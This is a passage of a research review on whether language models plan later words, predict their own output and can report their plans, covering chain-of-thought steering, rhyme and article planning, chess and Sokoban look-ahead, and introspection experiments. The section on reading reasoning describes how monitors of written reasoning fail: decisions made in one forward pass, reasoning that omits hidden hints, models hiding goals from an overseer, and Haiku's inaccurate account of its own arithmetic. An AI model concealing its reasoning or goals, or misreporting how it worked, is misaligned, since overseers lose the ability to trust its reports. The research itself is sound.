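| Social judgements | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer was easiest to predict in advance on tasks where reasoning helped least. On logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the other four models had even lower AUCs, between 0.69 and 0.78, so they probably work out much of the answer while writing.

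The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in cases the models had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they inserted reasoning that contained a mistake, the answers changed more often, and on the anachronisms task more than half changed in every model. The models could answer those questions without any reasoning, but they often followed a misleading argument when given one.

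To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of it to the hidden states in one layer at every token after the prompt. This often reversed a correct answer. Random directions of the same length had less effect, especially in the larger models, and their effect tended to level off at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question.

Steering changed the model's reasoning along with its answers, and another model sorted these changes into types. In some cases, the steered model generated a false premise and drew a valid conclusion from it. For example, one response supported its judgment that a sentence was plausible by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

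Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show the models could still reason, and that the unsupported conclusions show the answer didn't depend on the text. But the steering continued throughout the response, including at the answer. It could have pushed some responses towards "plausible" while the model was writing its premises, and others only when it wrote the final choice. Neither effect requires the answer to be fixed in advance. The researchers acknowledge that the steering may have directly affected the choice of answer token, and they leave the test of stopping it before the answer to future work. Changing only the state at the colon would be an even more direct test.

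They also doubt that the probe finds a stored answer. The direction mostly promotes tokens for general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A model that has recognised an impossible event has practically answered the question, but it may not represent that its answer will be "no".

### What a reader of the reasoning can rely on

Developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. This works best when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. The model comes closest to needing it on the logic questions, so a monitor would learn more from the reasoning there than on the anachronism questions, which the model could answer without it. Harmful decisions that a model can make in a single forward pass are therefore the hardest to catch this way.

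Even so, reasoning written to fit an answer is not necessarily deceptive. Cox and colleagues argue that when a model is already confident, it is efficient to write little or to ignore a slip in its argument. Such reasoning is a problem when the early answer is wrong or has a cause that the text leaves out. They cite a study of reasoning models in which fewer than 20% of responses disclosed using a hint hidden in the question. A monitor that only checks whether the argument is valid would also accept a false premise like the one about Messi.

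Probes could flag responses whose answer was readable before the reasoning began. But the evidence comes from small models not specially trained in reasoning. In the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested, probes could sometimes read the answer in advance, but steering seldom changed it. This could mean that such models depend more on what they write, or only that the steering method does not work on them. Hanna and Ameisen also warn that a model might pursue a hidden goal without writing about it, but they saw little complex planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

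### Does a fixed amount of computation rule out planning?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is deciding whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A computer can confirm every theorem that does follow, but there is no limit on how long this may take, and if the theorem doesn't follow, the search may never end. A language model asked for a yes or no does the same amount of work whether the theorem is easy or hard, so it must get some cases wrong or guess.

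For an answer given in one token, the argument is sound, because no fixed amount of computation can solve every instance of a problem whose difficulty has no limit. But this doesn't rule out a model preparing a rhyme or choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming, since a forward pass through dozens of layers can be enough for such small problems. A model can also spread the work over several tokens, since attention can use results from earlier positions.

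Written reasoning avoids the limit in another way, because each additional token brings another forward pass. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude it in a footnote, arguing that it changes the prompt. That is reasonable if the question is what a single pass can do, but it leaves out how people now use these models. The results on the logic questions are consistent with both views. Gemma 2 9B got about two thirds of them right when it had to answer at once, and nearly 90% when it could write first.

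Failure at a task is poor evidence, on its own, that a model has reached a limit on its computation. In the path-finding experiments, accuracy under ordinary training fell from 92% to 60% as the paths grew longer. Training the model to predict several tokens at once raised the 60% to 85% without adding any computation per token during generation, so much of the drop must have come from what the model had learned.

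Kambhampati and colleagues also use a more demanding definition of planning, which is producing a sequence of actions that can be carried out and reaches a goal, as checked by an outside program. They report that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans met this standard on average. Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of a set of block-stacking problems without a worked example but none when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, which suggests that it was recalling familiar plans. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and their scores are no guide to current models. Finding a future word in a hidden state doesn't show that a model can plan in this sense, since it can prepare a rhyme without being able to search for a valid sequence of actions. The path-finding models come closer, but their graphs were small enough for a fixed amount of computation to be sufficient.

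## Is preparing for a later word a form of self-prediction?

Self-prediction means representing one's own future output. Gemma 2 9B seems to do this when it represents an "-ick" rhyme after reading "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" and then ends its own line in "trick". But a hidden state can also match what a model later writes for reasons that don't involve the model representing anything about itself.

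### Three readings of a planned word

Suppose a user pastes a published poem containing this couplet into Gemma. Gemma computes its hidden states at the line break after "brick", and the second line comes from the poem. Now suppose the user pastes only the first line and Gemma writes the second. In either case, a representation of "trick" at the line break could be one of three things. It could be a text forecast, an estimate of how the text continues, whoever writes it. It could be a cause of the model's own later word, which would make it more like an intention. Or it could be a prediction about the model itself, which would have to represent in some form that Gemma itself will write "trick".

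| Reading | If the second line comes from the poem | If Gemma writes the second line |
|---|---|---|
| Text forecast | right or wrong about the poet's line | right or wrong about Gemma's line |
| Cause of the later word | no effect on the printed line | helps to produce "trick" |
| Prediction about the model | out of place, because Gemma isn't writing | true if Gemma writes "trick" |

Gemma's hidden states at a line break can't depend on later tokens, so if the text up to that point is the same, they are identical whether a poet or Gemma writes the next line. So they can't encode a forecast in one case and an intention in the other. The two cases differ only outside the network, in whether a program adds the poet's next word to the text or Gemma's.

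A prediction about the model differs from one about the text because the state would have to represent who is writing. It can do this only if earlier tokens show who the writer is. In a chat they often do, because the format marks which passages the user wrote and which the model is to write.

### What speaks for self-prediction

When a model generates text, any forecast of the text to come is a forecast of its own output. Ma and Rui's probes showed that these forecasts are often right for the last words of lines that the largest models had written themselves. The forecasts also affect the words that come before the predicted one. For example, Qwen3 14B writes "an" because its state at "is" represents "accountant".

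Hanna and Ameisen also gave Qwen3 models the wrong article, "a" in place of "an" or the reverse, and let them continue. The best models still wrote the expected noun in 30% to 40% of cases, although almost any noun could have followed. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models sometimes plan so strongly for a word that they write it even when it conflicts with the article. A person who has already chosen a word may also use it after the wrong article.

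However, "handles financial records" was still in the prompt, so a model could have computed the noun again after the article, despite the mismatch. Removing the planned-word features in this test would show whether the earlier representation was responsible.

Preparing for a later word is self-prediction in a minimal sense, because the model represents something about its future output, often accurately. This preparation doesn't show that the model represents the output as its own.

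### The argument from base models

Language models first learn from text written mostly by people, and with teacher forcing, the model's own choices never enter that text. A representation of "accountant" at "is" lowers the loss because people who write "Someone who handles financial records is" tend to continue with "an accountant". Training at this stage therefore rewards the model for predicting what others wrote, not for making its own predictions come true.

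A forecast alone can produce the right article. If the noun comes directly after the article, a good forecaster gives "an" the probability

P("an") = Σ P(noun) · P("an" | noun),

where the sum runs over all the nouns that might follow. Suppose the state gives "accountant" a probability of 70% and "bookkeeper" 30%. Then "an" should get 70% and "a" 30%. If the program draws "an", "bookkeeper" is no longer possible and the sentence ends in "accountant". The model then seems to have chosen a noun and prepared for it, although it only estimated what would come. Removing "accountant" from the state would still make "an" less likely, so this forecaster could pass Hanna and Ameisen's test for backward planning.

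Base models have only been pretrained, not trained to act as an assistant or describe themselves, yet they also prepare for later words. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models, including 11 base models. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 11. Nainani and colleagues found planning features for code in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and Ameisen compared only the outputs of their base Qwen3 models and did not trace the features.

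A model therefore doesn't need a trained assistant persona to prepare a later word. But base models may have some information about language models, because recent training text includes discussions of language models and text they wrote.

Tuned models may also work differently. Maar and colleagues found that their planning measures generally rose with instruction tuning. According to Pochinkov and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, changes how models represent future information and leads to more structured text. Because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, its predictions of upcoming text become more specifically predictions of what it will write. So the evidence from base models shows that a model can prepare for a later word without a self-concept, but leaves open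 whether tuned models use one.

The features also don't seem to be about the model, since they respond to the planned word in any context. This counts against interpreting the state as a prediction about the model. It is only weak evidence against interpreting the state as something like an intention, because a person about to say "accountant" presumably uses their ordinary concept of an accountant.

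Hanna and Ameisen's search would also have missed any feature that meant roughly "the assistant is writing this," even if that feature influenced the result. The search kept only features that promote the planned noun or respond mainly to it, and such a feature would do neither.

### What an injected word shows

Changing a mere forecast doesn't change the outcome, just as moving a barometer's needle from "fair" to "rain" doesn't bring rain. If a planned word were a mere forecast, researchers could replace it and the model would still write the same line.

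Ma and Rui found something similar at the line break in Llama 3.1 70B, where a probe could predict the rhyme from the hidden state, but replacing that state almost never changed the rhyme. In two other models, the representation does influence the later word. Replacing the state in a single layer of Gemma 3 27B changed the rhyme in up to 63% of completions, and most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's lines ended in the word that Lindsey and colleagues had injected.

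*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the Haiku result as evidence that the model represents a goal state in advance and uses it to shape the words leading up to it. It compares this to a limited form of trying out alternatives before acting, which the psychologist Kenneth Craik described. Such a goal state could represent the word "rabbit" at the end of a line without representing the model itself.

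Interventions can show whether a representation affects the output, but not whether it is an intention or a forecast the model acts on. A language model writes by forecasting probabilities for the next token, and the program samples from them, so anything that changes the forecast changes the text.

The same source describes a small transformer trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the whole board from its hidden states. When they flipped one piece on this internal board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The edit changed the position from which the network was predicting, but we wouldn't say that the network intended the piece to be flipped. Injecting "green" into Haiku might similarly change the model's estimate of what kind of poem it is continuing.

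### Chess networks that represent later moves

Networks that play games are a useful comparison because they can represent later actions without language or training text about neural networks. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes this research as examining whether such networks "represent their own future actions" and whether they use these representations.

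Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible continuations, but they examined the network alone. It is a transformer that processes each of the 64 squares the way a language model processes a token, and it chooses a move in one forward pass.

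"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it does not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. To test whether the network uses the later move when it chooses the current one, the paper replaces the hidden state at one square with the state from a slightly altered board.

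The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had an unusually large influence on the choice of current move. Replacing that square's state in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the current move's landing square, replacing the state of the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

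Information about the later move reaches the current one partly through a single attention head in layer 12, which often attends from the landing square of the current move to that of the later one. Setting only this attention weight to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe could also read the later landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network's weights were random. The later move thus influences the current one, much as an upcoming noun influences the article before it.

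It is less clear that this is a prediction about Leela's own play. The developers trained this version of the network on games that an earlier model played using search, so, like a language model in pretraining, it learned from moves it had not chosen. Jenner and colleagues also took the later moves from the best line in each puzzle and kept only puzzles that the network solved. The network's own later moves are therefore hard to tell apart from the best ones in their data.

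The network's input labels the pieces as the player's or the opponent's, and rotates the board so that the player is always on the same side. But "player" refers to whichever side is to move, not to the network, so the same network can play either colour.

Look-ahead can also include the other side's moves. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) studies an image model trained to draw only its own next move on a chessboard. The researchers trained probes on one million puzzles to predict the squares of the opponent's reply and of the model's follow-up move. The probes predicted both moves more accurately than any baseline, including a description of the board that gave the correct first move. These results show only that the moves can be decoded, but they fit a forecast of the whole game better than a representation specifically of the model's own behaviour. In Leela,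 the squares of the opponent's reply mattered less than the squares of the player's later move. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the reply may usually have been obvious.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solution a chess network "forgets", and argues that learned priors can override its look-ahead. A later move that a network represents can therefore affect its choice in some positions but not in others.

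### A plan for boxes

The Sokoban networks come closer to self-prediction because they learned from their own play. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid and can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a recurrent network with only 1.29 million parameters, which carries a hidden state from one step of the game to the next. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards successful play without giving the network an explicit model of the game.

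They count a plan as causally represented if a simple probe m can predict the network's later actions,

a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), for k > t,

and if changing the hidden state changes those actions as the probe predicts. Here z_t is the present hidden state, s_k is a possible later state of the game, and a_k is the action the network would take there. For example, the probe may predict that if a box is on a certain square, the network will push it to the right. This definition refers to the network's own actions, but it doesn't require the network to represent itself.

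Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The right answers depend on what the network does, so researchers can determine them only after it has finished a level. The probes did far better when given the network's hidden states than when given only the board. The researchers could also steer the network by changing these representations.

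Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe could predict the movement of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To change a planned direction, they made the smallest change to the hidden state h that raised the probe's score for a new direction to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p),

where p is the probe's vector for that direction. In a later study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could do without probes. Individual channels of the hidden state, which are grids of numbers laid out like the board, directly represent movement in one direction. The table shows how often a change of either kind led the network to take one of the alternative actions.

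| Representation changed | Through a probe | Through channels |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of boxes | 82.5% | 86.3% |
| Movement of the player | 20.7% | 53.2% |

The plan is easier to change through the box channels than through the player-movement channels. This is partly because the player-movement channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the researchers did not filter out the other cases. Still, the most influential part of the plan concerns what will happen to the boxes. Other channels record the player's position, but they represent the player as just another object on the board.

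The network builds its plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove the last few steps, so that another path can take its place. In a language model, similar competition between planned words would count as selection. Taufeeque and colleagues had earlier found no sign that the network generates several complete plans and compares their values, though they had low confidence in this result.

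At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo, and it seems to use this time to plan. Its plan changes 60% faster during these cycles than at other times. Giving it six extra steps of computation before it has to move raised the share of puzzles it solved by 4.7%. Training can produce this circling because delaying a push leads to more reward, so the behaviour doesn't show that the network represents how prepared it is.

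These networks show that a system can represent its later actions and act on those representations without language. They show less about whether such a system has a concept of itself. None of these studies looked for one, though the games don't seem to require it. Jenner and colleagues also caution against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from their results, and note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

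### Systems meant to have no model of themselves

Developers who wanted a language model without a self-concept might remove every text about language models from its training data and never train it to answer questions about itself. This could prevent some abilities, such as reasoning about how its developers test it, but the model would probably still prepare for later words. Predicting "an" from a representation of "accountant" requires knowledge of professions and English articles, which the model would still have. A network trained to play Sokoban also lacks facts about language models, yet it plans dozens of steps ahead.

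Training could also produce something like a self-model even if the designers leave one out. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network had learned part of a model of how its world changes, though nobody gave it one. That part is in the weights that represent how each move changes a position. A language model whose training data never mentions language models could still learn to estimate the habits of whoever is writing the current text. When it continues its own text, that writer is the model itself. Reinforcement learning on its own answers could strengthen this, because the habits it has to anticipate would then be its own. It could therefore come to predict itself well without any facts that identify it as a language model.

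Myopic training targets pre-caching, and it reduces performance slightly on ordinary text but greatly on the synthetic two-layer task. It would not remove information about the model that helps predict the next token, such as facts in the training text, so a myopic model could still describe itself fluently. It could also still represent "accountant" before "an", because that representation lowers the loss on the article.

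| | Withholding facts about the model | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit knowledge about itself | reduced | largely unaffected |
| Preparation that only helps later tokens | probably unaffected | reduced |
| A later word that also helps choose the next token | probably unaffected | probably remains |

These are predictions from how training works, and no study discussed here has compared the two measures in one model.

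To hide a goal from an overseer, a model would probably need both look-ahead and some representation of its own situation, so withholding facts about that situation might help prevent this. But Taufeeque and colleagues point to a different risk, that a network which reasons towards goals may acquire goals other than those its training was meant to instil. This risk doesn't depend on a self-concept, since a Sokoban network with the wrong goal could carry out a long plan to put the boxes in the wrong places.

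### Experiments that could decide between the readings

The most direct experiment would keep the first line of a couplet the same and vary who is supposed to finish it. Researchers could give a model several couplets by a fictional poet who always ends them with the name of a colour, followed by a new first line. One version of the prompt would say that the poet writes the next line, and the other would ask the model to write it in its own way. If the model's internal state at the line break is a forecast of the text, it should favour colours in the first version and the model's usual rhymes in the second.

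That result would show only that the model distinguishes between writers. To find a prediction about the model itself, researchers would need to identify a component of its internal state that is present whenever the model is the writer, regardless of subject or style. Removing that component should disrupt the model's preparation for its own later words but not its forecasts of other writers' words. If both depended on the same components, a separate self-representation would not be needed to explain the planned word. None of the studies discussed here ran this experiment. Most tested models on text that the models themselves would continue, so they could not distinguish the two cases.

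Another experiment could compare how often a model writes "a" or "an" with the probabilities it gives to the nouns that could follow. Researchers could measure those probabilities with a prompt that needs no article, such as "Profession:". Suppose the model gives "accountant" 70% and "bookkeeper" 30%. If it only forecasts the noun when it chooses the article, it should write "an" in about 70% of samples. If it settles on one noun before it reaches the article, it should write "an" almost every time. The prompt without an article might itself change the probabilities, so the test would need many nouns and several wordings. It would help to distinguish an intention from a forecast, but none of the studies reported it either.

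Hanna and Ameisen's test with the wrong article is part of a third experiment, which tests whether a plan persists when something interferes with it. The missing step is to remove the noun's representation from the states before the article and repeat the test. If the noun then became much rarer, the model would have been keeping its earlier choice despite the wrong article. If the noun stayed just as common, the model would have worked it out again from the description.

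Researchers have taken the comparison between base and tuned models further than the others. But Maar and colleagues, who steered both, did not look for components that appear only after tuning. Running the same search for planned-word features before and after reinforcement learning could show whether tuning only strengthens the ordinary features or adds something that responds when the model itself is the writer.

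## Can a model tell what it had planned to say?

If a model represents a later word as something it is going to write, it might also be able to tell a user what that word is. Developers could then learn about hidden plans by asking. But a language model can answer questions about itself fluently even when its answers aren't based on anything that happened inside it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an inaccurate account of its own arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues, in the study that found the planned "rabbit", also traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features estimate the rough size of the sum, others work out that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but it doesn't match the features that produced the answer. Anthropic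 suggests that Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to do addition separately. Similarly, poets often say that they found the rhyme first and built the line around it, and a model could write this about a line it had improvised.

### What a report of a plan would need

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its internal state introspective. The table applies them to a model that has read a first line ending in "brick" and planned to end the next line with "trick".

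| Condition | What it requires here |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model reports "trick". |
| Grounding | It would have reported "stick" if its hidden state had represented "stick". |
| Internality | It doesn't work out "trick" from what it has already written. |
| Metacognitive representation | It represents "trick" as something it planned, and doesn't just have a tendency to write the word. |

Accuracy is the easiest condition to check but proves the least, since Haiku could describe its addition correctly by luck. The last condition is the hardest to check, and Lindsey's experiments test it only indirectly, by asking yes-or-no questions. A tendency to write "bread" can make a model write the word, but that tendency alone doesn't determine how the model answers when asked whether it meant to.

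### Words put into a model's mouth

Some chat systems let users prefill a reply, which means writing its opening words and leaving the model to continue. Lindsey used this to test whether Claude models can tell their own words from someone else's. Lindsey showed the model an ordinary sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", asked which word came to mind, and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

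A model could recognize that it hadn't intended the prefilled word "bread" by rereading the sentence and judging that it was unlikely to have thought of bread. Or it could check the hidden states it computed before the reply and find that they don't represent "bread". To tell these apart, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence's tokens, before the prefilled word. The vector was the difference between the model's state just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and its average state for 100 other words. With the vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

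Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer disowned the word. Adding the matching vector made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often, but only in a range of layers around the middle of the network. Adding the vector for an unrelated word served as a control, to show that the effect depended on the matching word and not on adding just any vector. Adding the matching vector later, while the user was asking the question, had no similar effect, so the earlier hidden states influenced the answer.

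Of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. These results are best cases, because Lindsey used the layer and strength that worked best for each model. Lindsey also describes such abilities as highly unreliable. In a related experiment, Opus 4.1 had to detect that researchers had added a concept to its hidden states and name that concept. It succeeded about 20% of the time, even at the best settings.

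The result doesn't show whether the model consults an earlier intention or works out its answer afresh. The injected vector might act as a stored intention to say "bread", or it might make the model associate the sentence with bread, in which case working out the answer afresh would also lead to "bread". Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence correctly, to rule out that the injection had simply overwritten the text. But a model could copy a sentence perfectly while its hidden states also linked the sentence to bread. Lindsey acknowledges a continuum between recomputing an answer and consulting an earlier one.

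*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a related objection to experiments with injected concepts. It accepts that models can detect an injection, but asks whether they represent their own state or only detect and report that something is irregular. The same objection could apply to the prefilled word. "Bread" is an unlikely word after a sentence about a painting, but less unlikely when the preceding hidden states contain "bread". A model could call the word an accident because it is unlikely, without representing any intention.

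The experiment also involves only a one-word reply, so even a real intention to say that word would not count as forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which excludes the next token.

### A topic chosen before the answer

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, come closer to testing for planning because they ask about the topic of a whole answer. They wrote eight pairs of prompts, in which one prompt leaves the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other names one, as in "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". In 50 sampled answers to each open prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B gave its most common topic much more often than the base version gave its own.

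They then gave the tuned model the open prompt, prefilled the answer with "Haggis is", and asked it to finish the answer and say whether someone else had written the beginning. In the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Haggis is a good answer to the open prompt, so the model must have had some information about what it would have said instead.

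To find out where this information came from, G. and Lindsey replaced the stored values that attention reads from the tokens of the open prompt with those from the prompt about haggis. The probability of "prefilled" fell to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 in the other four domains. The reverse change made the model disown answers it had chosen freely in all eight domains, for at least one timing of the change. The change worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict, so it could not have affected the answer.

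G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores its intention at the user's tokens and compares it with the answer when someone asks. However, those tokens also hold the user's request, and after the change, attention retrieves a request to describe haggis from them. The model could therefore call an answer about pizza prefilled because it doesn't match the request, without using a stored intention. A cleaner test would keep the request the same and change only the topic the model had settled on, for example by steering.

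Their study does weaken the idea that the model simply notices surprising text. They identified directions in the hidden states that track how surprising each token is and how uncertain the model is about the next one. The part of the change that lay along these directions had no effect on the verdict when applied alone, while the rest of the change reproduced the full effect. Llama's verdict therefore doesn't seem to come from its general measure of surprise. The models in the study do use surprise in another way, making more confident predictions when they read their own earlier answers than when they read other models' answers to the same questions, even when nobody asks about authorship.

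### Predicting an answer without writing it

These experiments asked models about words already in the text. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked about answers the model had not given. A typical question gives a prompt, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asks what the second character of the model's response would be. If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers then ran the prompt separately to see what the model wrote.

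Models did poorly on such questions at first, so Binder and colleagues trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If a model predicts itself only by learning patterns from examples, the second model should do equally well, or better if it is more capable. On tasks held out from training, each model did better at predicting itself:

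| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More examples would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself. In another test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

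Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Some layers would compute "Fuji", as if the model were about to write the word, and later layers would extract the second character. They did not look inside the models to check. If they are right, the mechanism resembles implicit planning, since a word the model doesn't write affects its output. But the model's self-prediction seems to extend little beyond the next word after a prompt. Even after training, GPT-4o predicted the third word of its output no better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer to that type of question.

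Models also failed to beat this baseline when asked about the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. Dong and colleagues' probes, by contrast, could predict the length of a response from hidden states at the end of the prompt. The two studies used different models and scored predictions differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a probe may find information in a hidden state that the model can't report.

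### Does a model know itself better than others do?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) criticises the comparison between two models. If they differ in training data or design, one may predict itself better simply because the other is a poor match for it. According to Lindsey, this research found that models predict similar models better, but have no further advantage when predicting themselves. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, but attributes this to their access to the abstractions they have learned. On this view, the results show self-modelling but not a model's awareness of its own processing.

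Later studies disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model predicted them. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models judged whether a sentence they had already written was generated at a high or low temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. They did no better than chance, or than other models judging the same sentences.

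In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour better than a different model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. Some of this advantage could come from written reasoning that only the model itself had seen, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning.

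The choice of task may explain part of the disagreement. Even Binder and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour when the question was whether a user's challenge, such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. Such behaviour may follow general patterns that any capable model can learn. The particular word a model is about to choose is harder for another model to guess, so predicting it should be a better test.

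*Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that training a model to predict its own behavior may create a mechanism for that task, so the results may reveal little about what the model could do before that training. A study of planned words could avoid this problem by testing models that have had no such training.

### Is a planned rhyme in a form the model can report?

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a hidden state that a model can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from how a small change in a hidden state h at layer l would change the last-layer states at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer:

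token scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h)),

where W is the model's own output matrix and norm rescales the vector. A high score for "soccer" means that states like this one tend, across many texts, to make the model write "soccer" either now or later. It doesn't mean that the model will write "soccer" in the present text.

The lens gives a direction for each token, which researchers can use to replace one word with another in the model's hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such replacements put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

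They then split ordinary vectors for the same concepts into a part that the lens directions can express and a remainder. Exchanging the first part worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the remainder contained about 93% of the vector's variance. What a model can report therefore seems to depend on a small part of its hidden state. The result doesn't establish that the model had settled on soccer before it had to name the sport, because the exchange applied to every token, including the last one before the answer.

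Gurnee and colleagues also tested a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The planned word was in the reportable part of the hidden state, and it affected the word before it. This is a single couplet, and the swap again covered every position. Only the last two words changed, so this is also a case of preparing a short phrase.

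In the rhyme experiment, the model was not asked about its plan. The word "fight" was in a form that the model could probably have reported, but another experiment shows that even then a report may not describe what guides the writing. When the model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it must keep track of the number of characters to know when to start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65.

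So the model could report the length of a line correctly, but the report depended on a representation that it did not use to place the line breaks. Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic was wrong, but even an accurate report can fail to describe the process that produced the text. For rhymes, the change from "fight" to "light" suggests that the model does use the reportable representation when it writes, so a direct test is worthwhile.

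### Asking for the rhyme in the middle of the couplet

In none of the experiments described here did researchers stop a model in the middle of a couplet, ask which word it planned to end on, and compare its answer with its hidden states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a separately trained copy of the model to read the rhyme from a hidden state, rather than asking the model itself.

The test would need a model in which researchers know where the planned rhyme is represented. Gemma 3 27B is a good candidate, because Ma and Rui, and separately Maar and colleagues, changed its rhymes by intervening at the line break. Researchers could give it the line ending in "reddish brick", stop it at the line break, and ask which word it will end the next line with.

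If a model were asked which rhyme it had planned for the second line of a couplet and answered "trick", this would prove little, because it could have guessed the word from "brick" at the end of the first line. Researchers would have to change the plan without changing the text, by steering the model's state at the line break from "trick" towards "stick". Both words rhyme with "brick", so the first line would not reveal which one the model had planned. The researchers would then let the model finish the couplet in one run and ask it for its planned rhyme in another.

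| Does the line now end in "stick"? | Does the model now report "stick"? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The report depends on the representation that guides the line. |
| Yes | No | The model works out its report from the text. |
| No | Yes | The added word reaches the report without being a plan. |
| No | No | The steering failed, or the plan is somewhere else. |

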